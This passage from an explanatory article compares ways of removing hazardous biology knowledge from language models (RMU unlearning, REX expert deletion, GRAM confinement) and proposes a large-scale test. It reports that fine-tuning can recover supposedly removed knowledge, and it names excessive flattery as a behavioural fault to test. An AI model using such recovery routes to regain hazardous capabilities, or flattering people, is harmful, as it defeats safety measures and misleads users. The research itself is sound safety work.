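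| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

The RMU models regained most of their hazardous knowledge when trained on data that left the subject out, so RMU had largely hidden that knowledge. REX did much better, but under different conditions, because Jin and colleagues reattached the hazardous experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. They argue that the experts absorbed the updates related to hazardous biology, so deleting the experts removed those updates too. That helps a developer who does all the fine-tuning before release. But anyone who fine-tunes the public version won't have those experts, and the experiment didn't test that case.

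Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU scores, though they make up only 15% of the questions. Moving the knowledge after training therefore didn't avoid entanglement.

### A test at larger scale

The evidence on model size is encouraging but incomplete. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With both methods, the removed subjects became harder to recover as the models grew. But the recovery test used only 512 passages, about half a million tokens, and the researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. They also don't know whether instruction training or reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation.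 Anthropic says it hasn't applied GRAM to any Claude model.

In a decisive experiment, a developer would train three models of at least 100 billion weights on the same data: one with a removable part, one with the subject filtered out and one with nothing removed. All three would go through the usual instruction training and reinforcement learning. The developer would then delete the removable part and give the finished models to outside testers, who would fine-tune them first on ordinary data and then on the removed subject.

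If ordinary fine-tuning restored knowledge of the subject in the model with the deleted part but not in the filtered one, the rest of the network must have kept some of that knowledge. If both models still performed equally poorly on the subject and needed the same number of tokens to relearn it, confinement would have worked as well as never teaching it. The comparison would have to match the models' general ability, as Shilov and colleagues did, and the labels should contain the kinds of errors a real classifier makes.

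The same experiment could test how well a developer can plan ahead. After training, a separate team would list the faults it found and try to fix each one by deleting a module. If most of the faults were spread across several modules or lay in the shared weights, confinement would remain useful for removing known subjects but wouldn't offer a general way to make repairs last. The test should include at least one behavioural fault, such as excessive flattery, because success with virology or Spanish wouldn't show that a habit found in every kind of conversation can be confined to one module.
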